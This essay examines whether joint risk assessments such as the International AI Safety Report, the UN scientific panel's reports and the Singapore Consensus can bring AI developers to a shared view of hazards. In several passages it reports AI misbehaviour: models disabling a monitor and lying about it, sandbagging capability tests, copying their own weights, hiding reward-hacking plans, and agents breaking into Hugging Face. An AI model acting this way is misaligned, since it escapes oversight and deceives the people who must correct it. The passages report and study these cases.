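# Can shared scientific risk assessments bring AI developers to a common view of the hazards?

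## What AI developers disagree about, and how a shared assessment could help

Frontier developers are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. They disagree about which dangers of their technology are real, how large those dangers are and what would prove it. One response to similar disputes over the ozone layer, the climate, nuclear reactors and aircraft was a shared scientific risk assessment. This is a document or study that several parties write together or accept, and it describes what is known about a hazard and how certain that knowledge is. A hazard is something that can cause harm, and the risk is how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. Two companies can therefore agree that a hazard exists and still disagree widely about the risk.

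### What the companies dispute

Developers disagree least, in principle, about the danger of misuse, in which someone with criminal aims uses a model to break into computer networks or develop a pathogen. Most of developers' published safety frameworks cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, advanced cyber capabilities and advanced autonomous behaviour, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by an international group of experts. But the companies disagree about where the danger begins. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares three companies' rules on cyberattacks. Google DeepMind bases its threshold on how much extra harm it expects a model to cause, while OpenAI bases its threshold on what the model can do, such as automating a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. Anthropic's policy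 of February 2026 had no cyber threshold, although the company continued to test for cyber capabilities.

Developers disagree more sharply about misalignment and loss of control. Misalignment occurs when a model pursues aims or uses means that its developer did not intend. Loss of control occurs when AI systems operate outside anyone's control and control is hard or impossible to regain. In September 2026, two months after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that some of their models had acted on their own, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that without more work on safeguards, AI agents acting as a swarm could be capable of seizing the internet within six to twelve months (Veiga, 2026, *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*). Within days, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that market forces and competition would push companies to make their models safe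 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*).

Part of this disagreement is about who should make decisions, rather than about a hazard. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) described executives at Meta and OpenAI objecting to a view common inside Anthropic, that people should hand some decisions to superintelligent systems once those systems decide better. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that Amodei has often argued for human control and that the company trains its model, Claude, not to undermine human oversight. No measurement could settle whether people should stay in charge of decisions that AI systems would make better.

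The third dispute concerns the pace of automated AI research, in which AI systems develop new AI systems with little or no human involvement. Here the parties do have measurements, which are compatible although they seem to conflict. The research organisation METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, moved their forecasts earlier because of this estimate. A month before METR's estimate, Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, described a test of whether AI agents could discover a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. The agents' best attempts reached 15% of the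 human technique's gain, after experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing. METR estimated how fast a whole company moves with AI's help, whereas this test measured whether an agent can carry one research project from idea to result. Someone who expects a runaway process can therefore cite the first accurately, and a sceptic can do the same with the second.

### Twenty-five interviews

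Company statements don't show how much the people inside differ. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 researchers to discuss automated AI research. They interviewed the 25 who agreed, for 40 to 60 minutes each, in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier companies, four had left one, nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at nonprofits.

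Twenty of the 25 interviewees named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI systems could improve themselves recursively, each generation designing a better one. Seventeen described much the same route, from coding tools to systems that do research on their own. Interviewees disagreed about how hard that route would be. Current staff at frontier developers mostly saw a clear path ahead, former staff had mixed views, and several academics saw major obstacles that only conceptual breakthroughs would remove. Half of the 20 who gave a clear answer expected companies to keep such systems for internal use (the paper's abstract gives a higher figure, 17 of 25). When interviewers asked what evidence would change their minds, 22 discussed milestones, but they favoured different ones. Eight pointed to coding ability, five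 to a demonstration that a system can do a piece of research unaided, and a few to measured gains in productivity. Interviewees also disagreed about "red lines", limits whose crossing should trigger a large response from developers or governments.

Frontier staff also disagreed with one another. One thought "singularity" was a good word for self-improving AI because he could not see past that point, while another expected something "much more gradual". But Field and colleagues concealed the participants' employers, so readers can't tell whether any two people who disagreed worked for the same firm, and participants generally said their colleagues shared their views. There is better evidence of division within Anthropic. Mills described the view on handing over authority as a consensus among "some employees", and the spokesperson did not adopt it. Veiga noted that two former Anthropic safety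 researchers had publicly complained that existential threats were receiving too little attention.

The sample also overrepresents people who already think about automated AI research. Seven participants came from a search for published work on the subject, and ten came through recommendations and professional contacts. The figure of 20 out of 25 may therefore be much too high for AI researchers at large.

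### Four levels of agreement

AI developers can agree on some questions about a hazard without agreeing on others: whether it exists, how large it is, what evidence would settle the dispute, and what to do about it. Asking only whether they agree is therefore too coarse.

Google DeepMind and OpenAI both list cyberattack as a hazard, and Anterola and colleagues judge that DeepMind's threshold and the lower of OpenAI's two describe roughly the same harm. But the companies differ on what evidence should count. A model could cross OpenAI's threshold by showing a capability while DeepMind, which looks for expected harm, saw no reason to act. Both companies also rely heavily on internal tests that outsiders cannot check. The two frontier researchers who picture self-improvement differently agree that it could happen but disagree about the size of the hazard, since a gradual change would leave time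 to react and a sudden one would not.

In September 2026, AI developers openly disagreed about what to do. According to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026), Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, both supported a slower and more coordinated pace, and their companies committed to giving outside evaluators continuing, employee-like access. Zuckerberg held that safety was up to each company, according to ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026).

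AI developers can agree on what to do before they agree on a hazard or its size. Five of the people Field and colleagues interviewed preferred transparency to rigid limits, partly because they were unsure where the technology was heading. Companies may also agree on a hazard and its size but still do nothing because each is waiting for the others to act.

### How an assessment can change minds or conduct

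The simplest way a shared assessment can help is to supply evidence that one party lacked. METR's study of Anthropic gave rivals better evidence of the company's pace than its own claims, though Mowshowitz (2026) complained in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic had redacted part of the study.

An assessment can also supply a common vocabulary. Anterola and colleagues tried to translate the companies' cyber rules into one unit, expected harm per year. For each type of attack, they multiply the number of attempts by the chance of success and the damage per success, subtract the same product for a world without AI, and add up the differences. They also adjust for how a model is released, since one that anyone can download and modify poses more risk than one behind a company's controls. Their input values are illustrative, and they found the evidence on biological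 weapons too limited to give a number. Two companies that disagree about what counts as "severe" could still use the formula to find out whether they disagree about the number of attempts, the chance of success or the damage.

A shared assessment could also create common knowledge of a hazard, meaning that every developer knows about it, knows that the others know, and so on. Google DeepMind acknowledges in its framework that its precautions protect society only if other relevant organisations provide similar protection. A company in that position may believe a hazard is real and still hold back from taking precautions, because it cannot tell whether its rivals believe the same. A public assessment that all of them accept removes that doubt. Acceptance by some developers also makes others more likely to accept it, since people are more inclined to judge information credible when others already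 do, as Cash, Clark and colleagues (2002) observed in *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries*.

Lastly, an assessment can make a hazard harder for a company to deny. A company whose own scientists have signed a finding must contradict them in public if it later calls the hazard speculative. This works only to the extent that the finding is worded definitely, because, as Cash and colleagues point out, opponents of an assessment will highlight whatever uncertainty and disagreement they can find.

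Some environmental assessments have had great influence and others hardly any. Clark, Mitchell and Cash (2006), in *Evaluating the Influence of Global Environmental Assessments*, describe a long research programme that asked why. The researchers expected the content of the reports, and the links between their producers and users, to explain most of the variation. Midway through, they concluded that in almost every case they should study the process around the report instead. Influence came from that process, in which scientists, officials and others gathered data, argued, explained and learned, both before and after publication. Scientific quality was only one of three conditions for influence. Users had to find the work relevant to their decisions (salience), technically believable (credibility), and the product of a fair process that took account of their concerns (legitimacy).

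Past failures show what each condition means. Cash and colleagues cite the Global Biodiversity Assessment, which was intended for the parties to the biodiversity convention. The parties largely ignored it because it addressed questions of little interest to them. In the early years of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), participants from developing countries objected that it included too few of their scientists and perspectives. Meeting one condition can also make another harder to meet. Involving decision makers helps experts ask useful questions, but it can make the answers look political.

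This trade-off is awkward for AI because a panel may miss what matters inside the companies if it has no company engineers, but filling it with them invites the suspicion that the industry is assessing itself. The three qualities also depend on the audience's judgement, so Meta may see a text that Anthropic finds fair as advocacy for a rival. The findings rest on case studies, and Clark and colleagues offered them as propositions for others to test. They also treat the three qualities as necessary but not sufficient. People who are firmly committed to their goals, or who think that others respond only to power, may ignore an assessment that has all three.

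### Why good evidence can widen a gap

Suppose developer A puts the chance that a hazard is real at 1% and developer B puts it at 30%. A joint study then produces a result that is ten times more probable if the hazard is real than if it is not (a likelihood ratio of 10). To revise their estimates by Bayes' rule, both developers multiply their odds by 10. A's odds of 1 to 99 become 10 to 99, or about 9%, and B's odds of 30 to 70 become 300 to 70, or about 81%. Both have reasoned correctly from the same facts, but the gap between them has grown from 29 percentage points to 72.

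| Likelihood ratio | Developer A | Developer B | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no information) | 1% | 30% | 29 |
| 10 | 9% | 81% | 72 |
| 231 | 70% | 99% | 29 |
| 1,000 | 91% | 99.8% | 9 |

The gap between A's and B's estimates peaks at a ratio of about 15, and the ratio has to reach 231 before the estimates are as close as they were at the start. So a study that leaves the estimates further apart has not necessarily failed, because the parties may now agree on what to do. If both would delay a release at any risk above 5%, the weaker result is enough for both to delay, since B's estimate was above 5% from the beginning and A's now is too.

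If A objects that the test was so artificial that a model would have behaved that way whether or not the hazard was real, then A's likelihood ratio is 1. A's estimate stays at 1%, while B's rises to 99.8% on the stronger result. They end up almost 99 points apart, although the study could have brought them within 9.

Partial doubt about a test weakens its evidence nearly as much. Suppose a sound test raises the alarm half the time if the hazard is real and once in 2,000 times if it is not, which gives the ratio of 1,000. An artificial test raises it half the time in either case. If A thinks there is a 10% chance that the test is artificial, the ratio falls from 1,000 to about 10, and A ends at 9% instead of 91%. More data from the same test would not help much, but it would help if A and B agreed on the design before anyone knew the result.

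The example separates two sources of disagreement: different starting views and different readings of the evidence. In principle, strong enough evidence overcomes different starting views, and forecasting studies have measured how much real experts change their minds. Different readings of the evidence call for work on the tests.

A third source of disagreement is different interests, which can remain even when developers agree completely about the facts. Suppose two developers both put the risk of a harm at 9%. The harm would cost society 100 units, including 10 borne by the developer that released the model, while a delay would cost that developer 2 units and nobody else anything. Delay is worthwhile for society if the risk is above 2%, but for the developer only if it is above 20%. At 9% the developer releases the model, and a better assessment gives it no reason to stop, though liability,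 regulation or a binding agreement with its competitors could.

The three causes are hard to tell apart because people rarely say which one influences them. The researchers who spoke to Field and colleagues used all three to explain the split between companies and universities. Some said that firm believers leave academia for the frontier companies, which would make the split a matter of starting views. A former frontier researcher attributed the split to having watched progress from inside a company, where earlier objections had "turned out to be false"; academics without that experience read the public record differently. Sceptics said that investors give the companies a reason to exaggerate what their systems can do. Academics had a professional interest too, since talk of an intelligence explosion could get them "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

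## The International AI Safety Report and the UN scientific panel

Two bodies write scientific assessments of AI risk for the world's governments. One has produced the International AI Safety Report since 2024, and the other, a United Nations panel, published its first findings in July 2026. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, chairs the first and co-chairs the second. Both write for governments, so they can influence frontier developers only indirectly.

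### A climate panel for AI

In October 2023 Mustafa Suleyman, who then ran the AI start-up Inflection, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, called for an AI counterpart to the IPCC. They wanted an independent body to tell governments what AI systems can do before anyone decided how to regulate them. About two weeks later, the countries at the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England, together with the EU and the UN, agreed to support a scientific report on advanced AI. Bengio (2024), in *International scientific report on the safety of advanced AI*, called the interim version of May 2024 "the beginning of a journey". Seventy-five experts contributed to it.

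The first full edition, Bengio (2025), *International AI Safety Report*, followed in January 2025 with 96 contributors. The UK government's *First International AI Safety Report to inform discussions at AI Action Summit* (2025) described it as inspired by the IPCC. The IPCC belongs to its member governments, but this report still has no permanent international host institution. Britain's AI Security Institute and Mila, a research institute in Montreal, run its secretariat.

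AI advanced faster than the report could be written. The writers stopped work on the 2025 edition on 5 December 2024, and before it came out OpenAI announced test results for a new model, o3. Bengio added a note at the front admitting that o3 had done well on a test of abstract reasoning that many experts, himself included, had until recently thought out of reach. Two shorter updates followed in the autumn of 2025. The first covered new capabilities, and the second, *International AI Safety Report: Second Key Update* (2025), appeared in November.

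The second full edition, published in February 2026, dropped bias, privacy, copyright and the environment to concentrate on "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities. This was partly because the new UN panel would cover the broader range of topics. The narrower scope focused the report more on the hazards that developers dispute.

### Who has the last word

A team of more than 30 people, led by Bengio and two lead writers, Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl, wrote the second edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Outside specialists read early drafts. An advisory panel of government nominees, a group of senior researchers, and reviewers from industry and civil society then commented on a consolidated draft. The writers considered all the comments and used those they thought appropriate, and Bengio has ultimate responsibility for the text. The government nominees gave technical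 feedback only, so no government could veto a sentence, whereas governments approve the IPCC's summaries line by line. The writers make no specific policy recommendations.

The contributors hold a wide range of views. The senior advisers include Geoffrey Hinton, who has warned that AI could cause human extinction, and Arvind Narayanan, who argues that AI is a normal technology whose effects will spread slowly. None of the 2026 writers lists a frontier developer as an employer. According to both lists of contributors, Pascale Fung advised on the first two versions before she joined Meta.

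Developers take part as reviewers. In 2026 the reviewing organisations included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Cohere, G42, IBM, LG AI Research and Naver. OpenAI was not listed in 2025, the Chinese developer Zhipu was listed in 2025 but not in 2026, and xAI was not listed in either year. The lists name organisations, not individuals, and do not show what any company objected to.

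Reviewing a draft commits a company to much less than accepting it would. Bengio and colleagues state that the text does not necessarily represent the views of the chair, any individual contributor or any supporting government, and the companies did not sign it. Meta could therefore call loss of control speculative without contradicting any finding it had endorsed. This arrangement protects the writers' independence, but it makes the report much less able to create common knowledge among competitors or to make a hazard harder to deny.

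The United States has withdrawn its support for the report. Saif Khan of the US Department of Commerce sat on the advisory panel for both the interim report and the 2025 edition. The 29 countries that nominated advisers for the *International AI Safety Report 2026* are the same as those on the 2025 list, minus the United States. Bengio confirmed that the US government had declined to back the new edition. According to *Disappointed But Not Surprised* (2026), a newsletter commentary, American officials had commented on earlier drafts, and their reason for withdrawing was unclear.

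The withdrawal probably did little harm to the text, since the advisers had no veto. It matters more for the report's legitimacy. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all kept reviewing drafts, but an American company that dislikes a finding can now point out that its own government does not back the report.

### Three versions of two hazards

The passages on biological weapons and loss of control show how the report handles disagreement. The table gives the main judgement on each topic in each version.

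| Version | Help with biological weapons | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | No strong evidence that current models pose this risk | Broad consensus that current models lack the necessary capabilities |
| January 2025 | Some ability to give instructions and solve problems in reproducing known weapons | The same consensus, with modest progress towards those capabilities |
| February 2026 | Several developers cannot rule out that their new models would help novices | Early signs of those capabilities, still below the level needed |

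The report's judgement on biology changed most. In 2024 it had only a few studies to draw on, and none clearly showed that a model helped people obtain pathogens more easily than the internet did. By January 2025 a model had sometimes produced better plans for making biological weapons than experts with internet access did, and one company had raised its rating of the risk from low to medium. A year later the report cited a study in which o3 outperformed 94% of specialists at troubleshooting virology procedures.

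They could also report that three rivals had added safeguards. OpenAI treated two of its 2025 products as highly capable in biology and turned on the safeguards that its rules require at that level. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections than any of its earlier models. Google DeepMind added protections after Gemini 2.5 Deep Think triggered an early warning under the company's framework. OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged that they lacked definitive evidence of the danger, but they acted because their tests could not rule it out.

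So the three companies agreed that the hazard was plausible enough to justify precautions, but its size remained in dispute. The most direct evidence comes from uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without an AI model. One recent study found that AI helped substantially with harmless stand-ins for weapons work. Earlier studies found little or no effect, but they used small samples and older models. Some experts argue that novices would still struggle to obtain equipment and regulated materials and to carry out complex procedures.

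Better studies are hard to run because researchers who tested weapons work directly could break national security laws or the Biological Weapons Convention, and governments classify much of the relevant data. So even developers who want to settle the question may have to argue over whether growing harmless bacteria is a fair substitute for growing dangerous ones.

The evidence on loss of control changed more than the conclusion did. The interim report relied on expert opinion because there was so little research, but warned that such opinion "cannot replace research". The 2025 report discussed mathematical arguments that AI systems would tend to resist control, and found them inconclusive. Some of the main models falsely assume that a system is equally likely to generalise from its training in every possible way. Many also rely on the idea that an AI system has "goals", which nobody can yet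 observe directly.

In experiments reported by 2026, when researchers told one model to achieve a goal "at all costs", it disabled a simulated monitoring system and then gave false accounts of what it had done. Other models scored lower than usual on capability tests when researchers told them that a high score would lead to restrictions. Another copied what it took to be its own code and weights (the numbers that determine a model's behaviour) to a new server. Bengio and colleagues stressed that these were laboratory results, that the behaviour was often rudimentary, and that agents still failed at long tasks. But the length of the tasks agents could complete on their own had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

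The International AI Safety Report has also become clearer about the source of the dispute. The 2024 edition traced it to different expectations about how fast AI would advance and what society would do to limit the risk. The 2026 edition described three conditions for loss of control: a system must be able to undermine human control, it must tend to do so, and people must deploy it where it has the opportunity. Sceptics can now say which condition they doubt. For example, they might accept that models can already deceive a monitor but expect companies to keep them away from critical systems.

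The conditions do not establish how likely loss of control is. Each version says that some experts consider it implausible and others take it seriously, but the passages do not show whether the sceptics are a small minority or a majority. The 2026 report also does not identify a test result that should change a sceptic's mind. It lists the lack of agreed thresholds among the gaps in the evidence, and adds that capabilities may combine in ways that would make any threshold hard to apply.

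The International AI Safety Report changed how it described a 2023 statement on AI risk, and the change had little to do with new evidence. Several hundred AI researchers and executives, including the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, had signed the statement, which said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The interim report noted that the statement did not explicitly mention loss of control. The 2025 edition said that loss of control was "among the concerns" that had led people to sign. The later description may well be right about many of the signatories, but the statement itself had not changed.

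### The evidence dilemma

The 2025 edition described an "evidence dilemma" that governments face when AI changes faster than researchers can study it. Early measures based on thin evidence may prove ineffective or unnecessary, but if governments wait for strong evidence, the harm may come first or become impossible to prevent. In 2026 Bengio and colleagues added that early measures can also do harm, and that ineffective ones can become entrenched.

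Developers face the same choice over their own precautions, and they can agree about a risk and still choose differently. Suppose two developers both put the chance that a hazard is real at 5%. Precautions cost 1 unit and prevent a disaster that would cost 100. Waiting a year will reveal whether the hazard is real, but perhaps too late for precautions to work. One developer puts the chance of learning too late at 10%. For this developer, waiting costs 0.05 × (0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 1) units on average, or about 0.5, which is less than the 1 unit it costs to act now. The other developer puts the chance at 50%, so waiting costs about 2.5 units on average and acting now is better. With these numbers, the two choices cost the same when the chance of learning too late is about 19%. The developers disagree about how much warning they will get, and more research into whether the hazard is real would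 not settle that.

According to the 2025 International AI Safety Report, warning is least likely to come in time if AI advances extremely fast and "deceptive alignment" is common, meaning that models behave well under observation while pursuing other aims. The report also mentions two ways to ease the dilemma. A company can commit in advance to specific safeguards if tests reveal a specific danger, which lets a release go ahead when evidence is missing. Alternatively, a regulator can require evidence of safety before a release, in which case missing evidence delays it.

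Stephen Casper, who worked on all three versions of the report, argued with two co-authors in 2025 that demands for strong evidence can protect an industry from regulation, as they once did for tobacco and fossil fuels. They think the first rules should make companies produce and share evidence. This weakens the dilemma, because a government can act early and learn more by doing so. Even a developer that considers the hazards imaginary might accept such rules, although it would still have to pay to comply and might have to reveal commercial secrets.

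In the same year, Sayash Kapoor, who worked on both full editions, and Narayanan instead favoured measures that would help in many possible futures, such as stronger defences against attack. They preferred these to restrictions that make sense only if one forecast of catastrophe is right. People who disagree about the forecast can support the same policy. But it helps less if the danger is a system that can get around the defences, which is what the other side fears.

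### Signs of influence on developers

The clearest sign of developers' interest in the report is that they keep reviewing its drafts, and that OpenAI joined in for the second edition. Evidence that the report influences what they do is harder to find. In 2025, each company decided on biological safeguards by applying its own framework to its own test results, although several rivals took similar precautions within months of one another. The report then described those decisions, so in this case information went mainly from the developers to the report.

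The report's ideas have also reached developers by other routes. Bengio chaired one of the expert groups that drafted the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply with European law. It would be difficult to separate the report's influence on the code from Bengio's own. The Singapore Consensus, an agreement on research priorities, builds directly on the report.

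The report also isn't why some companies take extreme risks seriously, since the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI signed the extinction statement months before the Bletchley summit. Meta is a better test of the report's influence. It reviewed both full editions, and Zuckerberg still did not support a coordinated approach in September 2026. He may accept much of the report's account of the hazards and disagree only about what to do, which the report leaves open by design.

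None of this measures whether the report changed anyone's beliefs. To measure that, researchers would have to ask people at the companies for their estimates of the risks before and after reading an edition, and compare their answers with those of similar people who had not read it. The February 2026 edition includes forecasts of AI capabilities from the Forecasting Research Institute, but these do not show whether the report persuaded anyone.

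### The UN panel

The UN took longer to set up a panel but gave it a broader mandate. In 2024, an advisory board created by Secretary-General António Guterres recommended a scientific panel, the news site Common Dreams reported. The General Assembly established it in August 2025, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The panel's 40 members serve in a personal capacity. The founding resolution allows no more than two members of the same nationality or affiliation and requires members to disclose conflicts of interest. The General Assembly appointed the members in February 2026 by a vote of 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay opposed.

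The panel covers the opportunities and effects of AI as well as its risks, but not military uses. Like the International AI Safety Report, it does not prescribe policy, and the UN does not have to approve its findings. The main difference is that the panel answers to a standing political process. Its annual reports inform the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting open to all UN member states. Bengio co-chairs the panel with the Philippine journalist Maria Ressa.

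Tony Oweke once negotiated on AI for a bloc of 134 developing countries. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026), he warned that a body loses its authority if it fails to balance political relevance with scientific independence. The UN panel has a stronger claim to represent the whole world than the International AI Safety Report, which Britain started. But that matters little to a developer in California, since the US government voted against the panel.

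The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI released its first assessment, the *Preliminary Report* (2026), on 1 July 2026, days before the Dialogue opened in Geneva. Its central warning is that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. The panel also restated the evidence dilemma, but gave only the half that favours acting early, which is that by the time the evidence is clear it may be too late to act. Its overall judgement of the technology was more even-handed. *UN report says policymakers are struggling to keep up* (Moon, 2026) quotes the panel's view that AI is "neither inherently good nor bad".

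Bengio went further in a statement quoted in Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). He pointed to growing evidence of deceptive behaviour by AI systems, and said science could not guarantee that more capable systems would not cause catastrophic harm. This claim is careful but does little to settle disputes, because someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at one in 10,000 and someone who puts it at one in three can both agree that there is no guarantee.

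### The September brief and after

The panel's second publication, a brief released on 21 September 2026, covered a security breach by AI agents. Between May and July, the agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test that OpenAI had started, according to Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026). Bengio said researchers had long warned that people could lose control of an AI system if it had a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue that goal, and surroundings that let it do so. He said all three had now come together "in a real system, not a laboratory".

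These are essentially the three conditions in the February edition of the International AI Safety Report. That counts in the brief's favour, because nobody can accuse the panel of inventing a standard to fit an incident that happened months after the report was published. The incident also showed how quickly an assessment can age. The February edition covered evidence published before December 2025 and reported the relevant behaviour only in rudimentary forms, in specific laboratory settings.

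But the two bodies define loss of control differently. The February edition uses the term for cases where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible, while the brief uses it for cases where humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. People did stop the Hugging Face incident, so it does not meet the first definition, though it could arguably meet the second while it lasted. Two developers could therefore accept every fact in the brief and still disagree about whether they had seen a loss of control.

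The UN panel offered two explanations for the incident. The obvious one is that people neglected basic cybersecurity. The more serious one is that current training methods can give agents goals that nobody chose, and that such agents may disregard safety rules they understand and hide what they have done. Both explanations can be true, but better barriers around tests would address only the first. A company that accepts the second must also question how it trains its models. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it said that uncertainty about the future was no evidence that the systems would remain controllable.

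Two days later, Bengio told the UN Security Council that the companies admit their products pose catastrophic risks but offer "no convincing technical solutions" (*Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, 2026). He is entitled to draw conclusions from his own findings, but he leads two bodies that avoid recommending policy, and a developer that suspects them of advocacy can now quote their chair. The February edition also mentions research into AI systems that make predictions but do not act as agents, and Bengio has a stake in that remedy because his nonprofit, LawZero, pursues it. Other scientists share many of his views, and large teams write the texts, but sceptics could accept the findings more easily if the chair had less of a public position.

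The panel's latest brief, published on 22 November 2026, shows that its main audience is governments. In it, the panel advises countries that they can benefit from AI without building frontier models, for instance by adapting models that anyone can download, according to Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026). The panel suggested that this approach could help countries avoid many AI risks. Bengio and colleagues had been more cautious in February, noting that developers cannot recall such models once they are public and that users can remove their safeguards more easily. The panel also called for effective guardrails on frontier models, but the brief is mainly about how countries without a leading AI industry can build their own capacity.

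It appeared a day before a special summit on AI safety in Barbados. According to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026), Guterres co-hosted the summit to help close the gap between fast-growing risks and many countries' ability to respond. Two months earlier, 135 leaders had raised concerns about AI at the General Assembly, compared with three in 2017. The panel's next annual report is due in time for the second Global Dialogue, in New York in May 2027. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) proposes that the diplomats chairing the Dialogue use the panel's work to decide its structure.

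## The Singapore Consensus on research priorities

The Singapore Consensus complements the International AI Safety Report by listing what scientists still need to find out about the hazards of AI. The first edition, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), appeared in May 2025, and a second followed in July 2026. Employees of AI developers contributed to the Consensus under their own names as well as their companies'.

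### A meeting to demonstrate agreement

The Singapore government brought together more than 100 people from 11 countries on 26 April 2025, two months after an AI summit in Paris. Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who helped write the Singapore Consensus, told Euronews (2025) that the summit had "left a misimpression that people don't agree about AI safety". The organisers, the Singapore Conference on AI, wanted to demonstrate "substantial consensus" on which research areas mattered. A meeting with that aim is weaker evidence of agreement than a survey would be.

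The contributors included four people from Google DeepMind, two each from OpenAI and Microsoft, and one each from Anthropic, Meta and xAI. Chinese participants came from universities and research institutes, such as Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and none from a large Chinese AI company. Britain, Japan, South Korea and Singapore sent people from their AI safety institutes. The list of contributors includes no US federal agency.

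A committee of eight scientists, including Tegmark and Bengio, wrote a draft based on the International AI Safety Report and 13 other sources, among them research agendas by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Participants then commented over several rounds, in writing and in person. Song and colleagues describe no vote and record no objections. They tried to include the topics participants suggested, which made agreement easier because nobody had to give up a topic to make room for someone else's.

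"Consensus" here meant that about a hundred specialists had a chance to object to a list of research topics, and the organisers judged that the result had broad support. Contributors took part as individuals, so the participation of two OpenAI researchers did not commit the company to anything.

### Three areas of research

The 2025 edition divides safety research into assessing risk, building trustworthy systems and controlling them after deployment. One problem in risk assessment is how to let outsiders test a model, ideally without giving them access to its parameters or showing the developer which tests they ran. Song and colleagues consider this technically possible, but engineers still have to build the infrastructure and decide how much access each kind of test requires. A solution could let outsiders check the internal tests that developers rely on.

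A central problem in building AI systems is getting a model to do what its developers mean when training rewards only what they managed to specify. One model wrote "let's hack" while looking for ways to pass programming tests without solving the problems. When its developer trained it to avoid such plans, it learned to hide them. Researchers therefore need training methods that remove the behaviour rather than teach the model to conceal it.

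For control after deployment, researchers want to know whether weaker systems can supervise stronger ones. They could give the weaker supervisor more computing power, or have it judge a debate between two strong systems. Neither method is sure to work on systems that exceed human ability. A group at MIT has outlined how to estimate the reliability of a chain in which each system oversees a more capable one. Developers who disagree about loss of control could at least argue over that estimate and its assumptions.

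### What rivals can afford to share

Song and colleagues argue that competitors gain from sharing some of this work, much as Boeing and Airbus share safety information. A serious accident at one company could harm people anywhere and turn the public against the whole industry, while some safety research gives the company that does it little competitive advantage. They call the topics of such research "areas of mutual interest".

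The argument relies on *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025), which is not independent support because Bengio and Sören Mindermann, who helped coordinate the writing in Singapore, co-wrote both papers. But Bucknall and colleagues are more cautious. They discuss rival countries, mainly the United States and China, but the dangers they describe also apply to companies. Joint safety research could make AI more capable everywhere, help a rival catch up, expose secrets, or let a partner hide a weakness in shared infrastructure. For example, training models on human ratings of their answers began as a safety technique but also made the models perform better.

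Bucknall and colleagues compared four areas of research and judged that shared protocols and ways to verify what others are doing with AI were especially suitable for cooperation. They cite a precedent from the early 1960s, when the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonations. Both countries wanted to avoid an accidental war, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons.

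The topics in the Singapore Consensus vary widely by this standard.

| Research or information | Why a rival might share it | What it could give away |
|---|---|---|
| Filters that remove weapons protocols from training data | No developer benefits from having such data | Very little |
| Hardware that proves what a computer is running | Each side can check the other's promises | Little, if the design protects trade secrets |
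| Reports of serious incidents | Others can avoid the same failure | The company's own weaknesses |
| Methods for drawing out a model's dangerous abilities | Everyone's tests improve | Help for people who want to misuse models |
| Techniques that make AI agents dependable | Fewer accidents | A commercial advantage |

The comparison with aircraft makers is weakest in the last row. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) describes doubts about reliability and security as a leading obstacle to the adoption of AI agents. If that is right, a developer that finds a dependable defence against prompt injection, in which hidden instructions hijack an agent, has a good reason to keep it secret. So if safety helps sell agents, it is harder to argue that developers lose little by sharing their safety research.

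Incident reports are a more promising case. In October 2026, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed an international pilot for reporting AI incidents, according to AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026). He argued that the lessons of a serious incident should not stay within one country or company.

### The 2026 edition

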